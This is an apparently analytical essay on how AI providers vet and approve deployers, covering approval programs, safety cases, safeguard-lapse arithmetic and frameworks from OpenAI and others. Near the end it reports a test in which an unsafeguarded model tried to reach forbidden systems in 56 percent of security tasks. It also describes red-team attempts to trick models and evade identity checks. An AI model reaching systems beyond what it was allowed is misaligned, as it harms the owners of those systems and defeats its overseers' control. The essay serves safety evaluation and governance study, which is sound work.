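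If a provider doesn't review changes, a developer could remove a safeguard the day after approval. One participant in the thread about the review funnel asked how OpenAI stops a published version from picking up later changes. The same question applies to any provider whose approved products run partly on someone else's computers. A provider could let developers fix bugs immediately and review only changes to safeguards, users or access to personal data.

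OpenAI's November 2026 usage policies brought approval back to the API. They added law enforcement uses and intermediaries that resell direct access to models. The October 2025 policies already barred national security and intelligence uses without OpenAI's review and approval. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) specifies that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply, so a police force whose contract already allows its use presumably doesn't need new approval.

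Under its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI won't support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, or high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgment. The principles don't exclude offensive military operations, and they subject software for choosing targets to closer scrutiny but don't ban it outright.

The principles also require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". Suppose a police force wants a model to flag reports from the public for urgent action, and one officer must confirm each flag. If the model raises 400 flags in an eight-hour shift, the officer has 72 seconds for each, without a break. Before approving the use, OpenAI could ask how much time the officer would have per flag. It would learn more from the answer than from a promise that a person will check each one.

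In some cases OpenAI can run the safeguards itself. OpenAI says that under one agreement for national security work, it keeps full discretion over its safety systems, runs the models in the cloud and has its own security-cleared staff involved. The customer can't quietly switch these safeguards off, as it could with safeguards it ran itself. However, OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that it may have limited visibility into some highly sensitive settings. There it wants government overseers to have the authority and access to check the work, with tools such as audit logs where the risk warrants them.

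OpenAI compares its decisions on such uses to a common law system, in which individual rulings gradually make the rules clearer. It promises to share these precedents within the company, but doesn't promise to share them with applicants. The GPT-3 guidelines let developers see in advance which uses would probably be rejected. By contrast, a police force can read the principles but not how OpenAI applied them to earlier police forces.

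EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) lists the conditions intermediaries must meet after approval. A reseller's safeguards must meet OpenAI's standard, and it must investigate suspected misuse, fix the problems it finds and enforce the rules consistently across its services. The stated aim is to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach the models. Another likely reason for the conditions is to guard against copying of the models. Infobae reports that OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 extraction campaign eventually found a related group of more than 15,000 users, compared with the 4,000 accounts behind the campaign's peak. A reseller could put a group of that size behind a single account.

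OpenAI can test some of these conditions without the reseller's help. It could open an account with the reseller under another name, send requests that its own filters would block, and check the responses. It could also report misuse and time the reply. Neither test would cover the reseller's customers, who may have built products with end users of their own.

OpenAI also allows case-by-case exceptions to its other prohibitions. An exception may require written terms, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This limit would prevent a buyer from acquiring an approval along with a company, as Conversion.ai seems to have done with Shortly. The policy doesn't set an expiry date for exceptions or commit OpenAI to listing them publicly. An end date or a scheduled check would be a sensible addition, since AI Dungeon ran for months under an exemption from OpenAI's filters.

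Monitoring is weakest for the customers that the 2026 rules single out, because a security agency may have to keep its work secret and a reseller's clients all appear under one name. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the rules, but requiring approval in advance makes more sense for these customers than for a shop running a chatbot.

The 2022 arrangement still applies to most deployers. The new policy widens a human-review rule for high-stakes decisions to include actions, transactions and submissions in areas such as housing, credit, insurance and medicine. A lender must have a person review these, but it doesn't have to identify the reviewer to OpenAI or provide evidence of the reviews before it launches.

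### What to settle before narrowing a review

A provider that wants to reduce its reviews should first find out which kinds of applications it refuses most. Suppose it reviews 10,000 applications a year at $100 each and refuses 200 bad ones. The reviews cost $1 million, or $5,000 per refusal. If 160 of those refusals come from a tenth of the applications, such as companion chatbots and medical advice, reviewing that tenth costs $625 per refusal, while reviewing the others costs $22,500 per refusal. The provider could reasonably stop reviewing the others, but it should keep reviewing that tenth.

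OpenAI could have let the safe categories launch freely and kept the review for the others. Its guidelines already marked some uses as almost always approved, and since June 2022 it had sorted applications into categories with their own requirements. Instead, within two weeks in the autumn, it dropped the wait and then the registration for every category. Developers might have tried to avoid a narrower review by describing a companion chatbot as a customer-service tool, so the provider would have had to check some descriptions against the traffic.

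The following questions apply to any provider in the same position:

1. What did the review change? The provider should count the applications that passed as submitted, those that passed after changes and those that never passed, with the reasons. An approval rate alone is too little to go on.
2. Would monitoring have caught last year's refusals? Staff can take each refused application and ask which signal in the traffic would have exposed it. If 30 of 50 refusals concerned forbidden text and 20 concerned missing human checks, monitoring can replace the review for the 30 at most.
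3. How much harm happens before monitoring works? A spam tool that runs for a week is a nuisance. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice to people in distress may do irreparable harm on its first day, so that category should keep its review even if monitoring is fast.
4. Can the provider still measure breaches? It can inspect a random sample of live products after the review ends. If it inspects 100 and finds no breach, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 percent. Without such a sample it will know only about the breaches that someone happened to report.
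5. What record will remain of each customer's purpose? A two-sentence registration delays nobody if the customer can launch at once, and it gives the provider a description to compare with later traffic and a person to contact.
6. Can a developer still ask? An optional review would help the careful developer who fears misreading the rules. It wouldn't stop a dishonest one, who wouldn't use it.
7. What would bring the review back? The provider should choose the trigger in advance, such as a breach rate above 2 percent in the sample or a new model with stronger abilities. After the review has ended, the staff who ran it will have moved to other work, and customers will object to every new form.

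A provider that can't answer the first two questions should run its review for a few more months and record the outcomes properly. The delay would annoy developers, but the records would be hard to reconstruct later.

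## How much weight an approval can bear in a safety argument

A provider that keeps an approval program, or brings one back, will probably want to cite it when arguing that a model is safe to sell. It might write, "Our deployers filter abusive text." Anyone who has to accept or reject that sentence should split it into five claims, because each needs different evidence:

- The provider required the filter. A contract or policy can prove this.
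- The filter existed when the provider approved the customer. Somebody other than the customer must have seen it working.
- The filter still exists. Only evidence from after the launch can support this.
- The filter works. Somebody has to test it with the kinds of users and languages the product serves now.
- The provider would learn if the filter failed. This depends on the provider's own monitoring, so nothing in the customer's application can support it.

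The filter protects end users only if it works today, but an approval is mostly evidence of how things stood when the provider granted it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind adopts a British Ministry of Defence definition under which a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A deployer supplies the application and much of the environment, so a provider with 900 deployers has to cover 900 environments that it didn't build.

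### What each program's evidence supports

The ratings below are judgments. "Strong" means software enforces the point or someone other than the customer checked it. "Some" means the provider saw part of the evidence. "Weak" means the provider relies on the customer's word or on someone happening to report a problem.

| Program and safeguard | Required | Existed at approval | Still exists | Works | Provider would learn of a failure |
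|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pre-launch review: filters and human checks | Strong | Some: a short video | Weak: traffic shows only a few safeguards | Weak: a few inputs, chosen by the developer | Some for forbidden text, weak for missing human checks |
| Limited Access for faces: human oversight | Strong | Weak: the customer accepts a duty | Weak: Microsoft may ask the customer to confirm its details | None: the customer keeps its own test results | Weak: complaints and the press |
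| Limited Access for voices: the speaker's consent | Strong | Strong, if Microsoft compared the voices | Some: the recording stays on file, but the uses may change | Some: Microsoft's description gives no error rates | Weak: the speaker has to notice |
| Verified Organization: any safeguard for end users | None from this check | None | None | None | Weak: the provider has a name to contact |
| Daybreak: the customer's own account security | Strong | Strong for individuals' hardware keys, weaker where organizations attest | Strong for individuals, since passwords no longer work | Strong against phishing, weak against malware | Some: monitoring of the account |

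The evidence is best for Daybreak because its safeguard is on OpenAI's own login page, and some of the worst is for human oversight of face recognition because that happens in the customer's office.

Structured access means letting people use an AI system through a controlled interaction without giving them a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes two kinds of control. Use controls, including vetting, govern who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer who doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building their own version.

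Shevlane cites OpenAI's approvals for GPT-3 as an early example. The arrangement works for the model because the model stays on OpenAI's computers. But the deployer's filter runs on the deployer's computers, where the deployer can edit or delete it. A downstream mitigation therefore limits how the model is used but isn't itself protected from modification, the same weakness Shevlane finds in openly published models.

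He also gives an example of a deployer's safeguard that the provider can see. A developer restricts a chatbot to mathematics questions by placing each question in a fixed template. The template contains a few sample answers, including a polite refusal to discuss an election, and GPT-3 tends to follow their pattern. Since the template goes through the API with every request, OpenAI could "in theory" notice if the developer made the chatbot more open-ended than promised. Software could compare the template with the approved one every day. A match would be strong evidence that the safeguard is still in place, but the provider would need separate tests to find out how often users can get around it.

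### An example with 1,000 applicants

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 companies apply for access and 900 of them have the required filter. The reviewers pass 98 percent of those 900 and half of the 100 companies without a filter. The provider approves 882 + 50 = 932 companies, and 882 of them, or 94.6 percent, have the filter. The review cuts the share of customers without a filter almost in half, from the 10 percent it would be with no review to 5.4 percent.

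Now suppose that 2 percent of the companies with a filter drop it each month. After *t* months the share that still has it is

0.946 × 0.98^*t*.

After two and a half months, the share of approved companies with the filter is no higher than it was among applicants on the day they applied. After a year, it is about 74 percent. If the provider checks every six months and gets lapsed filters restored, the share is lowest just before each check, at about 84 percent.

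These percentages understate the effect on end users, because an unfiltered product lets through far more abuse than a filtered one. Suppose, as in the earlier chatbot example, that a working filter misses 1 abusive answer in 20. If every deployer's model produces the same number of abusive answers and *s* is the share of deployers with a filter, the share of abusive answers that reach users is

0.05 × *s* + (1 − *s*).

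| Situation | Deployers with the filter | Abusive answers that reach users |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider's argument assumes | 100% | 5% |
| Just after approval | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| No review, at the start | 90% | 14.5% |
| Just before a six-monthly check | 83.8% | 20.4% |
| After a year without checks | 74.3% | 29.5% |

Even on the day of approval, users see twice as much abuse as the argument allows, and after a year they see almost six times as much. Even a filter that missed only 1 answer in 100 would lower the one-year figure only from 29.5 to 26.5 percent, because most of the abuse comes from products without a filter.

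### Which input matters most

A provider with money for one improvement could hire better reviewers, check customers again or find out why they drop their filters. The table shows, for each change alone, the lowest share of approved customers with a filter during the first year.

| Change | Lowest share in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 74.3% |
| Reviewers catch 90% of companies without a filter, instead of 50% | 77.6% |
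| Reviewers catch all of them | 78.5% |
| Customers drop the filter half as often, 1% a month | 83.9% |
| A check every six months | 83.8% |
| A check every three months | 89.1% |
| A check every month | 92.7% |

A perfect review adds about 4 percentage points, while an ordinary check twice a year adds more than 9. But if the check finds only half of the lapsed filters, the share falls to 79 percent by the end of the year, about the same as with a perfect review and no checks.

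The result depends on how often customers drop the safeguard. If 0.1 percent drop it each month, 93.5 percent of approved customers would still have the filter after a year without any checks, and a perfect review would raise that to 98.8 percent. In that case, the provider should spend its money on reviewers. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have published how often its customers drop their safeguards, so an outsider can't tell which case applies.

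Counting customers also gives a small homework app the same weight as a product with ten million users. Suppose that ten of the 932 approved companies each account for 5 percent of all traffic. If all ten have the filter, it covers about 97 percent of traffic. If one lacks it, coverage falls to about 92 percent, and if two lack it, to about 87 percent. Whether one large customer has the filter therefore affects coverage more than raising the reviewers' catch rate from 50 to 90 percent across all applicants.

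If each of the ten largest customers is as likely to have the filter as any other approved company, the chance that they all have it is 0.946 to the power of 10, or about 58 percent. A year later the chance is about 5 percent, so a provider that relies on its average would almost certainly be wrong about at least one of them.

Ten companies are easy to check. Suppose all ten have the filter at the start. If the provider checks only those ten every month, the filter covers at least 86 percent of traffic throughout the year. Checking all 932 companies every six months also keeps coverage above 86 percent, but takes 1,864 checks a year instead of 120. Factors other than traffic can matter too, so a small companion chatbot used by people in distress may deserve a place among the ten.

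### Vetting in a written safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show what it takes to give vetting a measured place in a safety case. Their imaginary developer sells an AI assistant that could help a novice cause harm on a large scale. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer estimates how much its safeguards help in four steps:

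1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
2. A paid red team tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes.
3. The developer adds time for the accounts that the red team would have lost to bans.
4. A mathematical model turns the extra time into an estimate of yearly harm, using experts' judgments of how long attackers would persist.

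Identity checks matter in the third step because they make a ban harder to evade. A separate red team tries to get new accounts past the identity check, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The main red team's members keep their accounts, but each time they would have lost one, the developer adds the time needed to replace it to their total.

The model then rests on one equation. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests an attacker needs answered, *Q* the number he could make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the days he spends getting around them. If *p*₀(*t*) is his chance of success after *t* days without safeguards and *p*₁(*t*) his chance with them, then

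*p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*).

With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose he needs 100 answers at 10 a day, which takes 10 days without safeguards. If he spends 30 days tricking the model and loses four accounts that each take 5 days to replace, *E*(*r*) is 50 and the project takes 60 days. The identity check accounts for up to 20 of those days, depending on how much of the replacement time comes from verification. If it accounts for all 20, the check prevents a good deal of harm if many attackers would give up between day 40 and day 60, and none if nobody would.

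A provider could test its application review by paying people to try to get a forbidden product approved and recording how many hours they needed. That number would be much more useful in a safety case than the number of forms the reviewers read.

The paper's imaginary developer also has to argue that its safeguards will stay in place. It cites its own procedures and the judgment that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. A provider can't make the same argument about its deployers' safeguards, because a deployer can remove its own filter and may well want to. For example, the maker of a companion chatbot would want to if the filter kept blocking conversations about grief.

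A provider may also discover a deployer's failure too late. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month. They simulate the sudden discovery of a method that defeats every safeguard, and in their example the risk exceeds the limit after three months, so one month is fast enough. If the same three months applied to a deployer's missing filter, the provider would have to discover the problem within two months to leave a month for fixing it. A check every six months would be too late for the two-thirds of failures that occur in the first four months after each check. The breach in AI Dungeon went on for about nine months.

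Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They also warn that this kind of argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, or where harm comes faster than the developer can respond. Many harms from deployed products are like this, since one terrible answer to a person in crisis can do serious harm. Clymer and colleagues regard a safety case as a continuing process, so a one-time approval can't serve as a safety case.

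Their method follows *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, guidance from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body where three of the six authors worked. The guidance has five steps. Roughly, as the example applies them, a developer states which people and which harms the safeguards must address, describes the safeguards, tests them over two steps, and assembles the results into an argument. The institute defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that the model's developer puts in place, which excludes review by a deployer's employee who reads answers before they go out. A provider could still follow the same steps for that kind of review, but would need the deployer's cooperation for most of them.

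### How company frameworks count vetting

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives vetting a formal role. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each plausible way a malicious user could cause such harm, OpenAI must rely on one or more of three claims:

- Robustness: the user can't get the dangerous help out of the model.
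- Usage monitoring: OpenAI will stop the user before the harm becomes unacceptable.
- Trust-based access: the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm.

Since one claim can be enough, OpenAI could in principle rest its whole argument on trust in its customers. But the framework suggests much weaker tests for trust than for robustness or monitoring. For robustness, it suggests red teaming, public contests to break the safeguards, and counts of successful attacks. For monitoring, it suggests testing each detection system and measuring how quickly staff respond. For trust-based access, it suggests only a gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse. That test reveals misplaced trust only after some abuse has happened, which makes it a poor test for harms that could kill thousands.

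The framework does mention a better test in its discussion of monitoring, which counts how many accounts a red team can create without OpenAI noticing. Clymer and colleagues propose a similar test. It measures whether a banned customer can come back, but doesn't show whether an approved customer deserves trust. OpenAI describes its lists as illustrations, so it may use stronger tests in practice.

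ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for not discussing how much assurance is enough, and considers this more worrying because any of several safeguards could suffice. The objection seems right for vetting in particular, because a reader of the framework can't tell whether OpenAI would accept one attacker in a hundred approved customers or one in a million. OpenAI may address this soon, since it was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

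OpenAI's argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra relied mainly on safeguards other than customer vetting. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of refusals, classifiers and later detection. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no comparable figure for how well OpenAI's vetting keeps attackers out, although access to Astra's advanced cyber functions depends on that vetting.

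OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal duties in California and the European Union, requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The measures it lists for finding new problems after release include classifiers, human review and investigations, but not customer vetting. If OpenAI relied on a deployer's filter, the filter's removal would be an obvious condition to record.

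Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. A 2024 version, since rewritten, let the company give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if it could show that other controls provided assurance equivalent to the full safeguards. Vetting could count toward that assurance, along with secure access, monitoring and stored logs.

Both companies prefer several safeguards to one. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it uses layers of safeguards so that when one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. In the example with 1,000 applicants, even a mediocre safeguard run by the provider does more than a perfect review. Suppose that the provider runs its own filter on all traffic and stops 90 percent of the abusive answers. The share of abusive answers reaching users after a year without checks would fall from 29.5 percent to about 3 percent, which is below the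 5 percent in the original argument. The provider's and deployers' filters might miss the same kinds of text, but that matters little here because most of the abuse comes from deployers with no filter.

### Reasons to count an approval, and reasons not to

An approval program can improve safeguards before anyone reviews an application. Suppose the requirement leads 30 of the 100 companies without a filter to build one before they apply. With the same reviewers, 96.3 percent of the approved companies would have the filter instead of 94.6 percent. OpenAI's forum offers some evidence of this effect, since developers dropped plans and changed products after reading the guidelines. But a company can also respond by moving to a model that nobody supervises, which would improve the provider's figures without making the public safer.

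Approval also gives the provider a named party who has accepted specific duties. This is most useful after a failure, when the provider needs someone to fix the filter or take responsibility if it was missing.

The power to revoke access is the best reason to give approvals weight in a safety argument. Shevlane points out that a developer who publishes a model can't take it back, but a provider can withdraw access when a use turns out to be harmful. Clymer and colleagues rely on the same power when they assume that the developer they describe could, in an extreme case, restrict access within a month. But revocation works only if the provider learns about the breach and is willing to lose the customer. A provider can also revoke access without having reviewed an application, so the review deserves credit only for what it adds, such as a clear condition that the customer has broken.

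The evidence in an application usually comes from the applicant, so a provider that counts 932 applicants' statements about their filters has not checked that the filters work. The statements may all be wrong in the same way, for instance if hundreds of small companies use the same free filtering software and an update breaks it.

The provider also has a conflict of interest, which Shevlane acknowledges, because it earns money from the customers it approves. If sales staff pressed the reviewers into passing 80 percent of the companies without a filter instead of 50 percent, the share of approved companies with a filter would drop from 94.6 to 91.7 percent. The effect on traffic could be larger, because sales staff will press hardest for the largest customers, and each of the ten largest in the example accounts for 5 percent of traffic. Shevlane suggests that governments could regulate access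 decisions or that providers could hand them to an outside body. Either would reduce the conflict of interest, though an outside body would still have to see inside the deployer's product.

Outside assessment is becoming more common for providers themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI would give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its models, monitoring systems and technical documents. If OpenAI can open its own systems to outsiders, it could ask its ten largest deployers to do the same. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require deployers as well as developers to secure the systems they control. Such a law would cover security against attackers but not necessarily a filter for abusive text. It would still let someone other than the provider demand evidence.

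A failure at a large deployer can also affect many people. If a popular social app loses its filter, millions could see the results before the provider has spoken to the deployer, while the same failure in a shop's chatbot may reach only a few hundred customers. An approval should therefore count for less the larger the deployer is, unless the provider's checks grow too.

### When an approval removes a safeguard

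A program like Daybreak relaxes the provider's safeguards for approved customers, so the provider needs much better evidence about each of them. OpenAI's test of its cyber models gives a rough idea of how much better that evidence needs to be.

In that test, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests for advanced offensive techniques and the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent, so a malicious customer would get about 63 times as much help from the specialized model. To keep the total help to malicious customers the same, the provider would have to make their share of its customers 63 times smaller. If it accepts 1 malicious customer in 100 for the ordinary model, it could accept only about 1 in 6,300 for the specialized one.

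It would be very hard to show by counting that fewer than 1 in 6,300 customers are malicious. A provider that thoroughly investigated a sample and found no malicious customers would need a sample of about 19,000 to be 95 percent confident of this. In November 2026 OpenAI described Daybreak's membership only as "thousands", and even investigating every member would not produce a sample that large.

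The factor of 63 is probably too high, because a determined attacker can trick the ordinary model into answering more than 1.5 percent of such requests. If the attacker could get answers to 10 percent, the specialized model would be only 9.5 times as helpful, and the limit would be about 1 in 950, which still requires a sample of nearly 3,000. The provider may also accept more risk in return for the help defenders get, but it should then argue openly that the benefit is worth the risk instead of claiming that vetting has kept the risk unchanged.

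Anthropic's standard of equivalent assurance fits this situation well because it requires the provider to show what replaces the missing refusals. Hardware keys, a fixed list of network addresses and close monitoring can all help replace them. OpenAI's plan for cyber defense bases its tiers on trust, mission need and defensive impact, and some of these criteria cannot help. A hospital's need for a strong model is a good reason to give it access, but it is not evidence that the hospital's accounts are safe from thieves.

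Vetting customers doesn't prevent a model from attacking systems without being asked. OpenAI tested for this behavior by giving models very difficult security tasks with tempting ways to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra made no such attempts. An approved customer with a clean record could have run Sol and caused a break-in without meaning to. The provider therefore needs evidence about the model and how the customer isolates it, as well as about who the customer is.

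A provider needs less proof to restrict a customer than to give one more access. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. If it misjudges an honest customer, that customer loses some help, which is unfair but seldom dangerous. Wrongly approving a customer for GPT-6 Cyber could harm people who never dealt with OpenAI.

### What a reviewer should ask for

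A reviewer here is anyone who has to judge a safety argument that cites approvals, such as a regulator, an auditor or the provider's own safety staff. They should ask for the following:

1. The risk estimate without the approvals. The provider recalculates it as if no deployer had the safeguard. If the risk stays within the limit, the approvals are a bonus and the reviewer can spend less time on them. In the example, abuse would rise to 20 times the assumed level, so the argument would need everything else on this list.
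2. The exact requirement and whom it covers. The provider states what share of traffic comes from customers with exemptions or approvals under older rules.
3. A test of the review itself. Somebody submits realistic applications without the safeguard. If the reviewers refuse all 30 of 30, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 10 such applications get through.
4. Recent checks of live products. These should include every large or high-risk customer and a random sample of the others. If 74 of 100 sampled products still have the filter, the true share probably lies between 65 and 82 percent.
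5. Results that show the safeguard works. The test should cover the product's current languages and users, and for large customers somebody other than the deployer should run it. For human oversight, the results should show how many of the software's mistakes the staff corrected.
6. A detection drill. A few deployers agree to switch off the safeguard for test accounts without telling the provider's monitoring team when. The provider reports how many failures the team noticed and after how many days, and compares this with the time in which serious harm could occur.
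7. The enforcement record. It should list how many approvals the provider has suspended or withdrawn, how long it took after discovering the breach, and how large the customers were. If a provider has only ever cut off small customers, its threat to cut off large ones deserves little credit.
8. An expiry date and a list of events that end the approval sooner, such as a new owner, a stronger model, a new group of end users or the removal of the safeguard. The deployer should have to report these events within a fixed number of days.

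For a program that relaxes safeguards, the reviewer should also ask how many attempts a red team needed to get approved with a false story or to take over an approved account. The provider should report how many approved accounts it has closed for abuse, how it found them and how much help the model had given their users by then.
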